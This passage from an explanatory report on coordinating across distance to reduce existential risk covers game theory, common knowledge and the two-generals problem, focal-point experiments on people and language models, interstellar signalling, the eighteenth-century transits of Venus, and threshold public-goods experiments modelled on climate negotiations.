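# Far Coordination on Existential Risk: What It Takes and What History Shows

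## What coordinating at a distance means, and why existential risk calls for it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. Researchers usually count nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, advanced artificial intelligence and very large asteroid strikes among the candidates. A single powerful state might be able to deflect an asteroid, but reducing most of the other risks requires many parties to act, or hold back, more or less together. Those parties may live on different continents or in different centuries, or may disagree about what is worth protecting. Far coordination means acting together across these gaps, where communication, monitoring and punishment are slow, weak or one-way.

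An existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. The definition in the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a policy study funded by Finland's foreign ministry, also includes a collapse from which the survivors can never rebuild. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition puts planetary disasters in a lesser class if humanity survives them. The objection has some ethical force, since a war that kills a billion people is hardly minor. But the narrow category matters a good deal for coordination, because it covers only disasters after which nobody gets a second attempt.

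People learned to run ships, mines and reactors partly by watching them fail. Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* that our habits for coping with danger grew out of trial and error on smaller disasters. After extinction or a permanent collapse, nobody could revise the rules. There are also few past disasters of comparable scale to learn from. The Global Priorities Project found no event in the last few thousand years that killed more than a fifth of the world's population. Coordination on an existential risk therefore has to work before the first failure, among parties who have never seen what they are trying to prevent.

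### Matching and defecting

People use "coordination problem" for two different difficulties. Suppose two rescue crews have lost touch in a storm, and each must pick one of two radio channels to listen on. If they pick the same channel, each crew gets a payoff of 3; otherwise, both get 0.

| | Second crew: channel A | Second crew: channel B |
|---|---|---|
| **First crew: channel A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
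| **First crew: channel B** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a pure coordination game. Both crews want the same outcome and neither could gain by misleading the other, yet they may still fail. If each guesses at random, they match half the time, for an average payoff of 1.5. With ten channels, they match one time in ten. One message would solve the problem if both crews knew it had arrived, which is harder to ensure than it looks. They might also match without talking by picking a focal point, an option that each expects the other to find obvious, such as the usual emergency channel.

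The prisoner's dilemma is a different sort of trouble. Each party can cooperate or defect, and the standard payoffs are these:

| | Second party cooperates | Second party defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First party cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First party defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second party cooperates, the first gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The first party therefore does better by defecting in either case. The second party reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Taking turns exploiting each other would also be worse than steady cooperation, because 5 and 0 average only 2.5. Messages alone do little good, since each party would promise to cooperate and then get more by breaking the promise. An outside enforcer can help, as can repeated dealings in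 which a party that defects today expects to be worse off for it later.

Existential risk looks at first like a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The Global Priorities Project classes the reduction of such risks as a global public good. The country that acts bears the whole cost, while the benefit spreads over the world. If a country with 4 percent of the world's population spends 10 to produce a benefit of 100, shared equally among all people, its own citizens get back 4. It does better to wait for another country to pay, and so does every other country of its size.

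An existential catastrophe also harms the party that defected. Suppose the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs hold, but each act of defection adds a probability *q* of a disaster that takes 100 points from every party. Defecting against a cooperator still gains 2 points but now loses 100*q* on average, so it is worthwhile only while *q* is below 2 percent. Above that, cooperation is the better choice whatever the other party does, and there is no longer a dilemma. Two governments that put *q* at 0.5 percent and 3 percent therefore face different incentives, even if they are negotiating over the same treaty. Much of what looks like selfishness in such negotiations may be disagreement about *q*.

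### Three distances

Physical distance slows communication. Before the telegraph, a government could wait months for an answer from another continent, and light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. The delay does the most harm in problems like that of the radio crews, who need little more than a message to coordinate. It also makes cooperation harder in a prisoner's dilemma, because news of a breach and the punishment for it both arrive late.

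Distance in time prevents reciprocity. People alive now can help or ruin the people of 2300, who cannot help or harm them in return. The Global Priorities Project describes temporal free riding, in which the present generation benefits from inaction and later generations suffer the consequences. Repetition, the usual remedy for the prisoner's dilemma, does not work here because the later generation can never reward or punish the earlier one.

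When two parties are distant in values, they no longer share a goal. They may sit in the same room and believe everything they tell each other, yet still rank the outcomes differently. This changes the payoff table, because an arrangement worth 3 to one party may be worth nothing to the other. Better communication can make that difference clearer without making it easier to resolve.

Parties are often distant in some respects and close in others. Late in the Cold War, Washington and Moscow could exchange messages within minutes but still wanted very different things. A colony around another star would at first be distant only in place. After centuries of drift, meaning gradual change in a party's values or ways of deciding, it might be distant from Earth in every respect.

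### Where the term comes from

In the strict sense, far coordination is coordination between parties so distant in space and time that communication is physically impossible. The term comes from "Far Coordination", a post on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum by DragonGod, a pseudonymous master's student of theoretical computer science in the United Kingdom. GreaterWrong (2022) dates the post to 23 November 2022. DragonGod hoped that a civilisation spreading out from Earth could remain broadly united, and wondered how it might do so once its parts could no longer talk.

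DragonGod offered these as early and rough thoughts, and did not always keep to the strict sense. The proposals include copies or simulations of decision-makers, which need no contact after parent and colony separate, but also periodic reconnection between the two, perhaps every million years. One LessWrong reader asked which actions anybody could be coordinating if communication is impossible, and thought "control" was a better word for fixing one's descendants' behaviour in advance. This objection applies to the strict sense. The wide sense covers any poor communication, with its complete absence as the extreme case. From here on, this report uses the wide sense except where the word "strict" appears.

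### Is humanity bad at this?

People disagree about whether survival depends on coordination. Jeffrey Ladish claimed on LessWrong that without it, future technology *will* cause human extinction. He was using Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing marbles from an urn, where a black marble is a technology that destroys the civilisation that finds it. The economist Robin Hanson objected that "will" was far too strong. Ladish granted that the next few centuries might pass without a black marble, but said he would be quite surprised if a thousand to a hundred thousand years did. Hanson replied that Ladish was assuming much more than that technology improves, and that his view was out of line with all our experience of technology so far. Ladish agreed that it didn't fit that experience, but pointed to evolution, where new kinds of organism have displaced old ones. Hanson answered that species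 do improve, but they don't tend to destroy themselves through a single improvement.

The two men disagree mainly about which past to extrapolate from, and neither had a precedent that fits well. Hanson seems right about the word "will". His point weakens the case for coordinating less, because that case requires only a real chance of an irreversible loss.

Even if coordination is needed, people disagree about how good humanity is at it. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2020) set out this disagreement as a dialogue with his opponents in *How good is humanity at coordination?* Shlegeris sees the history of nuclear weapons as a mess, with many near misses and reckless projects such as the "dead hand", a Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership had died. His opponents answer that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which they consider the best possible result.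 The two sides also differ in their forecasts about AI. By his account, people on his side tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 40 to 80 percent, and people on the other side at 1 to 10 percent.

As a test, Shlegeris's opponents propose imagining bets placed in 1945 on the number of nuclear weapons that states would fire in anger over the next fifty years. Shlegeris admits he would have lost that bet, but says he would have won most bets about conduct, such as whether somebody would build a doomsday machine. He also says the sizes of the errors matter. He might have given a 30 percent chance to no nuclear use. For various reckless acts that did take place, he would have given 30 percent, and he supposes his opponents would have given about 5 percent.

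One can check this with the logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes forecasters by the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The penalty is 1.2 for an event given a 30 percent chance and 3.0 for one given a 5 percent chance, so the opponents' penalty for one reckless act is larger than Shlegeris's for that act and the long peace combined. But Shlegeris chose both sides' probabilities after the fact. His opponent in the dialogue also points out that writers of the time, such as Bertrand Russell, seem to have given the peaceful outcome a very small chance. Shlegeris concedes this and ends by saying he feels very confused.

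Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, mostly endorsed the opponents' side in the comments. He takes the lack of really bad failures as evidence that some filter makes them unlikely, even if nobody can say what the filter is. He added that he would think the filter much weaker if Covid-19 turned out to be a failure of biosecurity. His inference is reasonable for the past but harder to apply to the future, because without knowing what the filter is, we can't tell whether it would stop a new kind of danger. The Global Priorities Project stresses that we have no track record with emerging technological dangers.

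Another commenter argued that the problem is how people weigh enormous risks, not how they coordinate, which they do superbly, as shown by the number of strangers whose work goes into a pencil. A 1992 experiment cited by the Global Priorities Project offers some evidence for this. Researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil ponds, and the answers were $80, $78 and $88. A reply in the thread said that shared resources get ruined even when everybody judges the danger correctly, because the gains go to a few and the losses fall on everyone. Both can be true. In terms of the payoff tables, misjudging how bad the disaster would be is a separate problem from the incentives that remain once people judge it correctly.

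Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume, at least on AI. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all lead companies that are racing to build it, and all say that it endangers humanity. She asks what would prevent them from agreeing on a mutual pause, working out how to verify and police it, and winning over the others they need, including the leader of China. Her post is a series of questions and doesn't explain how verification would work, so it doesn't show that the problem is easy. But the challenge is fair, because anyone who calls this a prisoner's dilemma should be able to explain why people who say AI endangers humanity would each do better by racing, whatever the others did.

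### What to ask of a historical case

Arguments this general soon run short of evidence. Particular episodes offer more, if one puts the same questions to each.

1. Which distance did the parties cross? A treaty between rival neighbours is poor evidence about promises to people not yet born.
2. What was uncertain? It might be the size of the danger, the threshold beyond which catastrophe follows, or the other side's intentions.
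3. Who could defect, and what would they have gained? Where nobody stood to gain, the case resembles the radio crews and has no bearing on temptation.
4. What made the effort hold? Candidates include fear of punishment, cheap substitutes, habit and belief.
5. How much was luck?

The question about luck is the hardest to answer, because only survivors can study the historical record. Lukas Finnveden illustrated the problem with numbers in a comment on Shlegeris's post. The example starts with even odds that humanity is competent with dangerous technology. If humanity is competent, there is a 70 percent chance that everyone survives, a 20 percent chance that only a twentieth of people do, and a 10 percent chance that nobody does. If it is not, those chances are 10, 20 and 70 percent. Given that everyone survived, the ordinary calculation compares 70 percent with 10 percent and raises the probability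 of competence from 50 to 87.5 percent.

But suppose we should reason as though we were drawn at random from the people who exist under each hypothesis, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption. The draw includes nobody from extinct worlds and very few people from ruined ones. If humanity is competent, the share of people who find themselves in an intact world is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.20 × 0.05), or 70/71. If it is incompetent, the share is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.20 × 0.05), or 10/11. These shares are nearly equal, so our survival is only weak evidence of competence, and the probability of competence rises only to about 52 percent.

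Philosophers have not settled which method is right, and a rival principle, the self-indication assumption, restores the figure of 87.5. Shah replied that the choice matters less than it seems for the actual record. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would have left nine tenths to remember it, so the absence of such disasters is close to ordinary evidence. That seems correct, and it limits the deepest form of the bias to claims about extinction itself. A more ordinary form remains at every scale, because a community whose cooperation failed completely may have left no archive, unlike one that lasted and has descendants who study how it managed.

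Historical cases are also biased towards contact. In almost all of them the parties met, wrote, traded or at least watched one another, and historians often know about the episode only through the letters and treaties that resulted. We can therefore use history to test far coordination in the wide sense, but evidence about the strict sense has to come almost entirely from theory and from experiments in which people choose without being able to talk.

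## Acting together when messages may not arrive

The two rescue crews in the storm would need only one message if both knew it had arrived. Computer scientists study this condition through a story that Jim Gray published in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals start without a plan, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by sending a messenger, who takes an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or captured.

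Suppose General A sends a messenger telling General B to attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows it, so A will not attack. B sends back an acknowledgement, but B can't tell whether it arrives, and B knows that A will not attack without it. So A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and then A can't tell whether that message arrived.

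No number of messages can guarantee that two generals attack together if any message may be lost. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves this by working backwards from the last message. Suppose a plan guarantees a joint attack after a certain number of deliveries. Whoever sends the final message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The final message is therefore unnecessary, and a plan with one fewer delivery would also work. Repeating the argument removes every message, but then the second general would never have heard of the attack.

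### Common knowledge

This result depends on the generals having common knowledge of the plan, which requires more than both knowing it. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The higher levels can change what people do, as Halpern and Moses show with a puzzle about children. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each sees only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. He asks again, and both say yes. Alice has reasoned that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, known from the announcement that he was muddy, and said yes the first time. Since he said no, she must be muddy. If the father had told each child in private, neither could have worked it out.

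The generals need the equivalent of the father's public announcement. Under any plan that works, a general attacks only with information that guarantees the other will attack too. Each therefore knows that both are attacking. Each also knows that the other has the same guarantee, so each knows that the other knows, and so on at every level. A joint attack thus requires common knowledge of the attack, but a delivered message adds at most one level. Halpern and Moses prove that when delivery is not guaranteed, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have been common knowledge with no messages delivered. The generals would not attack if no messages arrived, so under any plan that guarantees neither attacks alone, they never attack.

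Reliable messengers don't fully solve the problem. Suppose every message arrives, either at once or after a delay of up to a day, and neither side can tell which. The sender must wait a day to be sure that the receiver has the message. The receiver doesn't know when the message left, so it must wait a day after receiving it to be sure that the sender is sure. Each further level of knowledge about what the other side knows takes another day. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) points out that the same holds if the uncertainty is one nanosecond.

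A shared clock solves this problem. If both sides read the same clock and the message states when it was sent, its contents become common knowledge a day after that time. A shared clock can also create some common knowledge without messages. Halpern and Moses remark that when everyone has access to one clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. This lets the parties act at the same moment, but without messages they must have agreed beforehand what to do. Generals who had agreed before parting to attack at five would need no messenger.

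Many joint tasks also don't require everyone to act at exactly the same moment. If acting within the same hour is enough, the group can rely on a weaker state of knowledge: everyone learns the fact within an hour of everyone else and can count on the others doing so. Messages that reliably arrive within a known window can create that state. If messages may never arrive, they can't create it, and no plan can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other will eventually follow.

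### How joint action unravels

In *The Electronic Mail Game*, the economist Ariel Rubinstein (1989) found that the generals' problem remains even when the players weigh probabilities instead of insisting on certainty and, like real commanders, accept risks that look small after several messages. In his game, two players may face either of two situations, and only one player learns directly which it is. The numbers below come from the version in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017).

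A fair coin decides whether conditions are good or bad. In bad conditions, acting costs 2 whatever the other player does, and waiting costs nothing. In good conditions, the payoffs are these:

| | Column acts | Column waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Row acts** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **Row waits** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

Row learns whether conditions are good. If they are, Row's computer sends Column's computer a message, and each computer automatically answers every message it receives. Each message has a small probability *e* of going missing, so the exchange eventually stops. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and chooses an action.

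Consider a player whose last message got no answer. Either that message went missing, which has probability *e*, or it arrived and the answer went missing, which has probability (1 − *e*)*e*. The chance that it was the player's own message is therefore

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*) = 1/(2 − *e*).

When a player receives no answer, the chance that their own message was lost, rather than the answer, is always more than half, because an answer is sent only if the message arrives. If the chance of losing any one message, *e*, is one in ten, this chance is 10/19, or about 53 percent. More reliable equipment brings it closer to half but never below.

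With *e* at one in ten, if Column has received nothing, conditions are bad with probability 10/11. Even if Row would certainly act in good conditions, acting would bring Column an average of −19/11, so Column waits. If Row has sent one message and heard nothing, the message was lost with probability 10/19, in which case Column is waiting. Even if Column would act if the message arrived, acting would bring Row an average of 9/19 − 20/19 = −11/19, so Row waits too.

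Column, having answered one message and heard no more, faces the same calculation. With probability 10/19 the answer never reached Row, who is therefore waiting, so Column waits as well. The same reasoning applies to any number of messages. Even after seventeen, when both players know that conditions are good and know that the other knows it, through many levels, they still wait. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022), in *Rubinstein's Proof*, work through a version with a prize of 2 and a penalty of 4, in which a player who acts after any number of messages expects to lose more than 1.

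The result depends on how the penalty for acting alone compares with the prize for acting together. With a penalty *L* and a prize of 1, the step from one message count to the next holds only if *L* is greater than 1 − *e*. If the penalty were 0.5 instead of 2, a player who had sent one message and heard nothing could expect to gain 4/19 by acting, provided the other player would act on receiving it. Joint action would then be possible, though both players might still wait. So unreliable messages do the most damage where the penalty for acting alone is largest, as when a government considers giving up a weapon its rival may keep.

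### Ways out

Halpern and Moses noted that generals who accept a small risk can do better, but left the details to the reader. The easiest method is to stop asking for acknowledgements. Row sends one message when conditions are good and then acts. Column acts if it receives the message, and doesn't reply. If one message in ten is lost, Row's expected payoff from acting is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Once Column has the message, it is sure that Row will act. Neither player expects an answer, so neither has the reason to hesitate that a missing answer creates in Rubinstein's game.

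The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet developed the underlying idea in 1989. They replaced common knowledge with common belief to a probability *p*, which means that everyone thinks the fact is at least *p* likely to be true, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone else believes this, and so on. With a penalty of 2 and a prize of 1, players should act if they think the other is more than two-thirds likely to act, and a single unanswered message gives them 90 percent. With a penalty of 100, they would need just over 99 percent. Two copies of the message fall barely short of that. Three copies bring the probability to 99.9 percent if they go missing independently, but one jammed channel could stop all three.

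The philosopher Harvey Lederman thinks the unravelling should be blamed instead on the assumption that both players are rational, that both know this, that both know that they know it, and so on. Without that assumption, rational players can act together. Suppose each general has heard that the other might be a fanatic who attacks whatever the odds. A general who thinks this likely enough has a good reason to attack. So does a general who thinks that the other is rational but may believe himself to be facing a fanatic. In one of Lederman's examples, Column thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Row is reckless and acts after a single message. If Column has received one message, answered it and heard nothing more, acting has an expected payoff of 7/19, while waiting has a payoff of zero.

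Experiments favour at least part of this. Lederman cites several studies in which people playing close variants of the game for the first time often chose the risky joint action after only a few messages. He also points to the success of models in which people reason only a few steps ahead. Lederman argues that such players need not have missed the argument, since a general on his fourth message could follow it perfectly and still reason that any sensible counterpart would attack by now. That seems right for ordinary life, where people arrange to meet every day with little common knowledge. But Lederman shows only that attacking can be rational, not that the other side will attack. Where acting alone would be ruinous, a better channel would be preferable to relying on a rival's failure to think the matter through.

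### Choosing the obvious

All these remedies need either a channel or an earlier agreement. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how people could coordinate with neither. He asked an informal sample of people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if no place or time had been arranged. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He also asked people to call heads or tails, with a prize if they matched a partner, and 36 out of 42 called heads. Two people drawn from that group would match about three times in four, compared with one in two if they guessed at random.

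Grand Central and heads are focal points. They work through labels and shared habits, which game theory usually leaves out, treating the two sides of a coin as interchangeable. They help only in some games. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) observe in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* that if two players won by calling *different* sides, a shared preference for heads would not help, because neither would know who should call tails.

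Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested whether people match each other's choices by reasoning about each other or because they happen to like the same things. They gave the same questions to two groups of students. One group could answer as it pleased, while the other earned money by matching a partner. Asked for a boy's name, about 9 percent of the first group wrote John, compared with half of the second. Asked for a number, the first group most often wrote 7, at about 11 percent, but 40 percent of the second group wrote 1, which few in the first group had picked. The students trying to match had looked for a number that would stand out to a partner who was also trying to match.

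Ballestero and colleagues ran a similar experiment on people and on 16 large language models. When rewarded for matching, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 72 percent of the time on average, against 31 percent for two people. When rewarded for differing, copies still gave the same answer 27 percent of the time, against 3.5 percent for people. Similarity explains part of the models' success at matching, since copies also agreed more than people did when neither matching nor differing was rewarded. It doesn't explain all of it, because copies matched more often when matching was rewarded than when it wasn't. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly.

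Models did less well in a second test. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than twenty models multiple-choice questions that about fifty people had answered in experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In the main comparison, seven open-weight models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer depended more on culture. Longer reasoning didn't help. One model would write an elaborate justification and then choose the first option, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. When asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or beat people. The two studies are consistent if focal points depend on a shared background, since copies of one model have nearly everything in common, while different models, or models and people,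 have less.

Conflicting interests weaken focal points even among people with the same culture. In experiments that Vincent Crawford and colleagues published in 2008, paired players wanted to choose the same meeting point, but each did slightly better at a different one. In the worst cases, a difference of about two percent in the payoffs made players match less often than if they had chosen at random. This is discouraging for treaty-making without talks, because rivals rarely value two possible arrangements equally.

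### Signals between strangers

Astronomers who search for signals from other civilisations face the radio crews' problem in an extreme form. A sender and a listener who have never met must choose the same frequency, direction and time, when a question between them could take thousands of years to answer. Schelling used the choice of frequency as an example in 1960. *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (Wright, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) gives the 21-centimetre radio line as the most obvious candidate. Hydrogen, the most common element, emits at that wavelength, so radio astronomers anywhere would know it.

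Several proposals time signals by a conspicuous event in the sky. In one scheme from the 1970s, a civilisation broadcasts in every direction when it sees a chosen burst, and a listener elsewhere can work out when the signal from any given star should arrive. But broadcasting in every direction takes a lot of energy, and the listener still has to search the whole sky. *Hybrid Strategy for Coordinated Interstellar Signaling* (Seto, 2025) combines a burst with the centre of the Galaxy, a landmark that every civilisation in the Galaxy shares. Astronomers know its distance from us to about half a percent. The scheme bases its schedule on when the burst's light reaches the Galactic Centre. Each civilisation listens along a thin ring on its sky, centred on the burst and widening slowly over the years, and transmits in the opposite directions.

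Naoki Seto's preferred marker is GRB 221009A, a burst of gamma rays that reached Earth in October 2022 and was roughly forty times brighter in total than the next on his list. A burst like it may come only once in ten thousand years. The ring around it was about one degree in radius after two and a half years, and would reach the middle of the Milky Way's disc about 46 years after the burst. Seto calculates that if another civilization follows the scheme, searchers could cut the area of sky they need to examine by a factor of at least 200.

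The idea depends mostly on that "if". Seto had earlier proposed three other markers, namely a future merger of two neutron stars, supernovae recorded over the past two thousand years, and the close passes of a star around the Galaxy's central black hole. He set them aside for practical reasons, such as poorly known distances. A civilisation with better instruments might not have those problems. If ten schemes looked equally natural, two strangers would do no better than the rescue crews with ten radio channels. But a wrong guess wastes only telescope time, so the idea is worth trying even at fairly poor odds.

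### The transits of Venus

Astronomers had already used the sky as a shared clock in the eighteenth century, in a project that spanned two generations and a world war. Venus occasionally passes between Earth and the Sun and appears as a small black dot crossing the Sun's face. These transits come in pairs eight years apart, with more than a century between pairs. In 1716 the English astronomer Edmond Halley explained in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* how to use the next pair, in 1761 and 1769, to measure the distance to the Sun.

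Observers far to the north and far to the south would see Venus cross the Sun along slightly different paths. The crossing takes longer along the longer path, and each observer needs only a telescope and a good clock to time it. The difference in duration gives the small angle between the two lines of sight, and that angle, with the known distance between the stations, gives the distance to Venus. Astronomers already knew the relative sizes of the planets' orbits from Kepler's laws, so one distance in miles would give them the rest. Halley expected an accuracy of one part in five hundred.

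Halley was about sixty and knew he would not live to see the transit, so he urged younger astronomers to observe it. He asked for many observers in different places, in case clouds blocked the view for any one of them. He died in 1742. The French astronomer Joseph-Nicolas Delisle corrected Halley's choice of stations and promoted a variant of the method that required timing only the start or the end of the transit, if the observer knew the station's longitude. In 1760 he sent a map of the best places to observe from to about two hundred correspondents.

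Britain and France were fighting the Seven Years' War when Charles Mason and Jeremiah Dixon sailed for Sumatra in January 1761 to observe the transit of Venus. A French frigate attacked their ship in the Channel, killing eleven men. They wrote that they would rather not go on, and the Royal Society threatened them with prosecution. They set out again, too late to reach Sumatra, and observed from the Cape of Good Hope instead. Guillaume Le Gentil was on his way to Pondicherry, the French post in India, when he learned that the British had taken it. He watched the transit from the deck of a rolling ship and could make no useful measurement. Alexandre-Gui Pingré went to the island of Rodrigues in the Indian Ocean with a letter from the British Admiralty telling its officers to leave him alone. He timed the end of the transit through broken cloud. British ships raided the island a few weeks later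 despite the letter and left him stranded.

Elsewhere, success depended on the weather. Nevil Maskelyne saw mostly cloud on St Helena, while Jean-Baptiste Chappe d'Auteroche had clear skies at Tobolsk in Siberia. By the historian Harry Woolf's count, about 120 observers took part at more than sixty stations. Their estimates of the Sun's distance ranged from about 77 to 98 million miles, partly because many observers didn't know their longitude well enough. Venus also seemed to be joined to the Sun's edge by a dark thread, now called the black drop, which made it hard to tell when the planet had fully entered the Sun's disc or begun to leave it.

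Eight years later, with the war over, about 150 observers tried again. James Cook, Charles Green and Daniel Solander watched from Tahiti under a clear sky, though Cook noted that their timings differed more than they had expected. William Wales and Joseph Dymond spent a winter on Hudson Bay to be there for the transit. Maximilian Hell, a Jesuit from Vienna, observed from Vardø in Arctic Norway at the invitation of the Danish king. Chappe timed the whole transit in Baja California and died there within two months, in an epidemic that killed most of his party. Le Gentil, who had stayed in the East all those years, had returned to Pondicherry, which was French again, but a cloud covered the Sun for the whole transit.

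In 1771 Thomas Hornsby of Oxford combined the best observations and got 93,726,900 miles for the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The modern figure is about 92,956,000, so he was off by about one part in 120. That error was four times what Halley had hoped for, but the result was far better than anything available before.

The transit of Venus expeditions are a good test of coordination across distance, but they involved little temptation to defect. Astronomers acted on Halley's request decades after his death and on both sides of a war, but no danger was at stake. If clouds had covered every station, astronomers would have gone on using a poor value for the Sun's distance. Countries also had little to gain by defecting. A country that stayed home saved the cost of an expedition and could read the results later, but it gave up the credit, and its absence didn't spoil anyone else's measurement.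 Governments also had other reasons to send expeditions. Cook, for example, carried sealed orders to look for a southern continent after he finished on Tahiti.

The motion of the planets fixed the date of each transit of Venus, so the observers didn't need to confirm it with one another. They also didn't need to know whether any particular colleague had succeeded. An observer on Tahiti could go ahead, reasonably assuming that someone far to the north would have a clear view. Goodwill between the powers helped less than one might expect, given what happened to Mason, Dixon, Le Gentil and Pingré. The project survived their troubles because it had more stations than it needed and because a second transit came only eight years after the disappointing first attempt.

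## Sharing a burden when the danger point is uncertain, and how the ozone treaty managed it

Astronomers who missed the transit of Venus harmed mainly themselves. Efforts against a global danger usually cost far more than an expedition, and each country is tempted to let the others pay and still share the benefit. Economists call this free riding.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) recreate this temptation in a game for ten players. Each player starts with €31 and may spend up to €11 of it on chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each, much as later emissions cuts cost more than early ones. Every chip in the pool pays 5 cents to each of the ten players, whoever bought it.

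A cheap chip costs the buyer 10 cents and returns 5 cents to each of the ten players, or 50 cents in total. A selfish player therefore buys none, though each player ends with €35 if everyone buys ten cheap chips and only €31 if nobody buys any. This is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, as Barrett points out in his LSE lecture slides (2012), which use the same numbers in pounds. An expensive chip loses money even for the group, since it costs €1 and returns 50 cents in total.

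### A known threshold

With a catastrophe added to the game, every player loses €15 if the pool holds fewer than the threshold of 150 chips. Cheap chips alone can bring the pool only to 100, so the group also needs 50 expensive ones. The obvious split is 15 chips each, which costs every player €6.

A player who expects the other nine to give 15 chips each, or 135 in all, gains €9.75 by also giving 15. The chips cost the player €6, but they bring back 75 cents through the pool and prevent a loss of €15. Holding back even one chip would save 95 cents and lose the €15. Nobody has a reason to free ride, because the group needs every chip to avoid the loss. If all ten give 15, each ends with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody gives anything.

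If the player expects the others to give nothing, however, 20 chips can't prevent the disaster and the best choice is to give none. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, and everyone prefers the same one. It has become a coordination game, like the one the rescue crews would face if one radio channel were better for both. Talking helps because a player who promises 15 chips, and whom the others believe, will want to keep the promise.

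Barrett (2012) worked out when this happens in general in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*. If countries know the threshold, and avoiding catastrophe is worth much more than it costs, a treaty needs no other punishment, because any country that falls short brings the catastrophe on itself. If the benefit exceeds the cost by less, treaties typically achieve only modest cuts. Uncertainty about the size of the damage makes no difference. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, the last chip still costs 95 cents and saves €15 on average.

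### An uncertain threshold

Suppose instead that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. No single chip is then sure to be decisive. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. With the 5 cents from the pool, an expensive chip returns 20 cents to the player who paid €1 for it. The ten players as a group get back €2, so each would like somebody else to buy it.

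If nobody buys expensive chips, the pool can't rise above 100 and catastrophe is certain. Cheap chips then do nothing to reduce the risk, and each again returns only 5 cents for the 10 it costs. Self-interested players therefore give nothing and keep €16 each. If they all gave 20 chips, they would avoid catastrophe and have €30 each. But a player who expected the others to do so could give only the ten cheap chips, accept a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and get €38 on average.

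The width of the uncertain range determines which game the players are in. If the range covers *R* chips, one more chip lowers a player's expected loss by €15/*R*, at a net cost of 95 cents. The chip is worth buying to that player only if *R* is below 15/0.95, or about 15.8. So the group can rely on self-interest only if the catastrophe would cost each player more than paying alone for every chip in the uncertain range. With a range of 100 chips, the loss would have to be more than €95.

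An existential catastrophe might meet that condition, because a government would lose so much more than any precaution costs. But the condition depends on how the government itself values the loss. A government that cares mainly about the next few years may count only a small part of the damage, and a small country's own losses would hardly compare with the cost of protecting the whole world alone. The uncertainty about a new technology's danger point is also often much larger than a factor of two.

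### What players did

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran an early test in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the design. Each player in a group of six received €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept what they had left and the researchers spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the players had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the group.

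A fair share was €20. At a 10 percent risk, a player who gave nothing in a failing group could expect to keep €36, so letting the group fail was sensible. At 50 percent, giving nothing and giving a fair share left the same expected amount. The 90 percent risk was the main test of cooperation, because giving nothing left an expected €4. Even then, only five of the ten groups reached the target, compared with one at 50 percent and none at 10 percent. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* points out that most groups that failed did so narrowly, so their players paid most of the money needed to remove the risk but still faced it.

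Milinski's players could see one another's contributions but not discuss them, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg let theirs communicate. Barrett and Dannenberg divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten, with ten groups playing each of four versions of the chip game. Each player first proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, though neither was binding. After seeing everyone's proposals and pledges, the players chose what to give.

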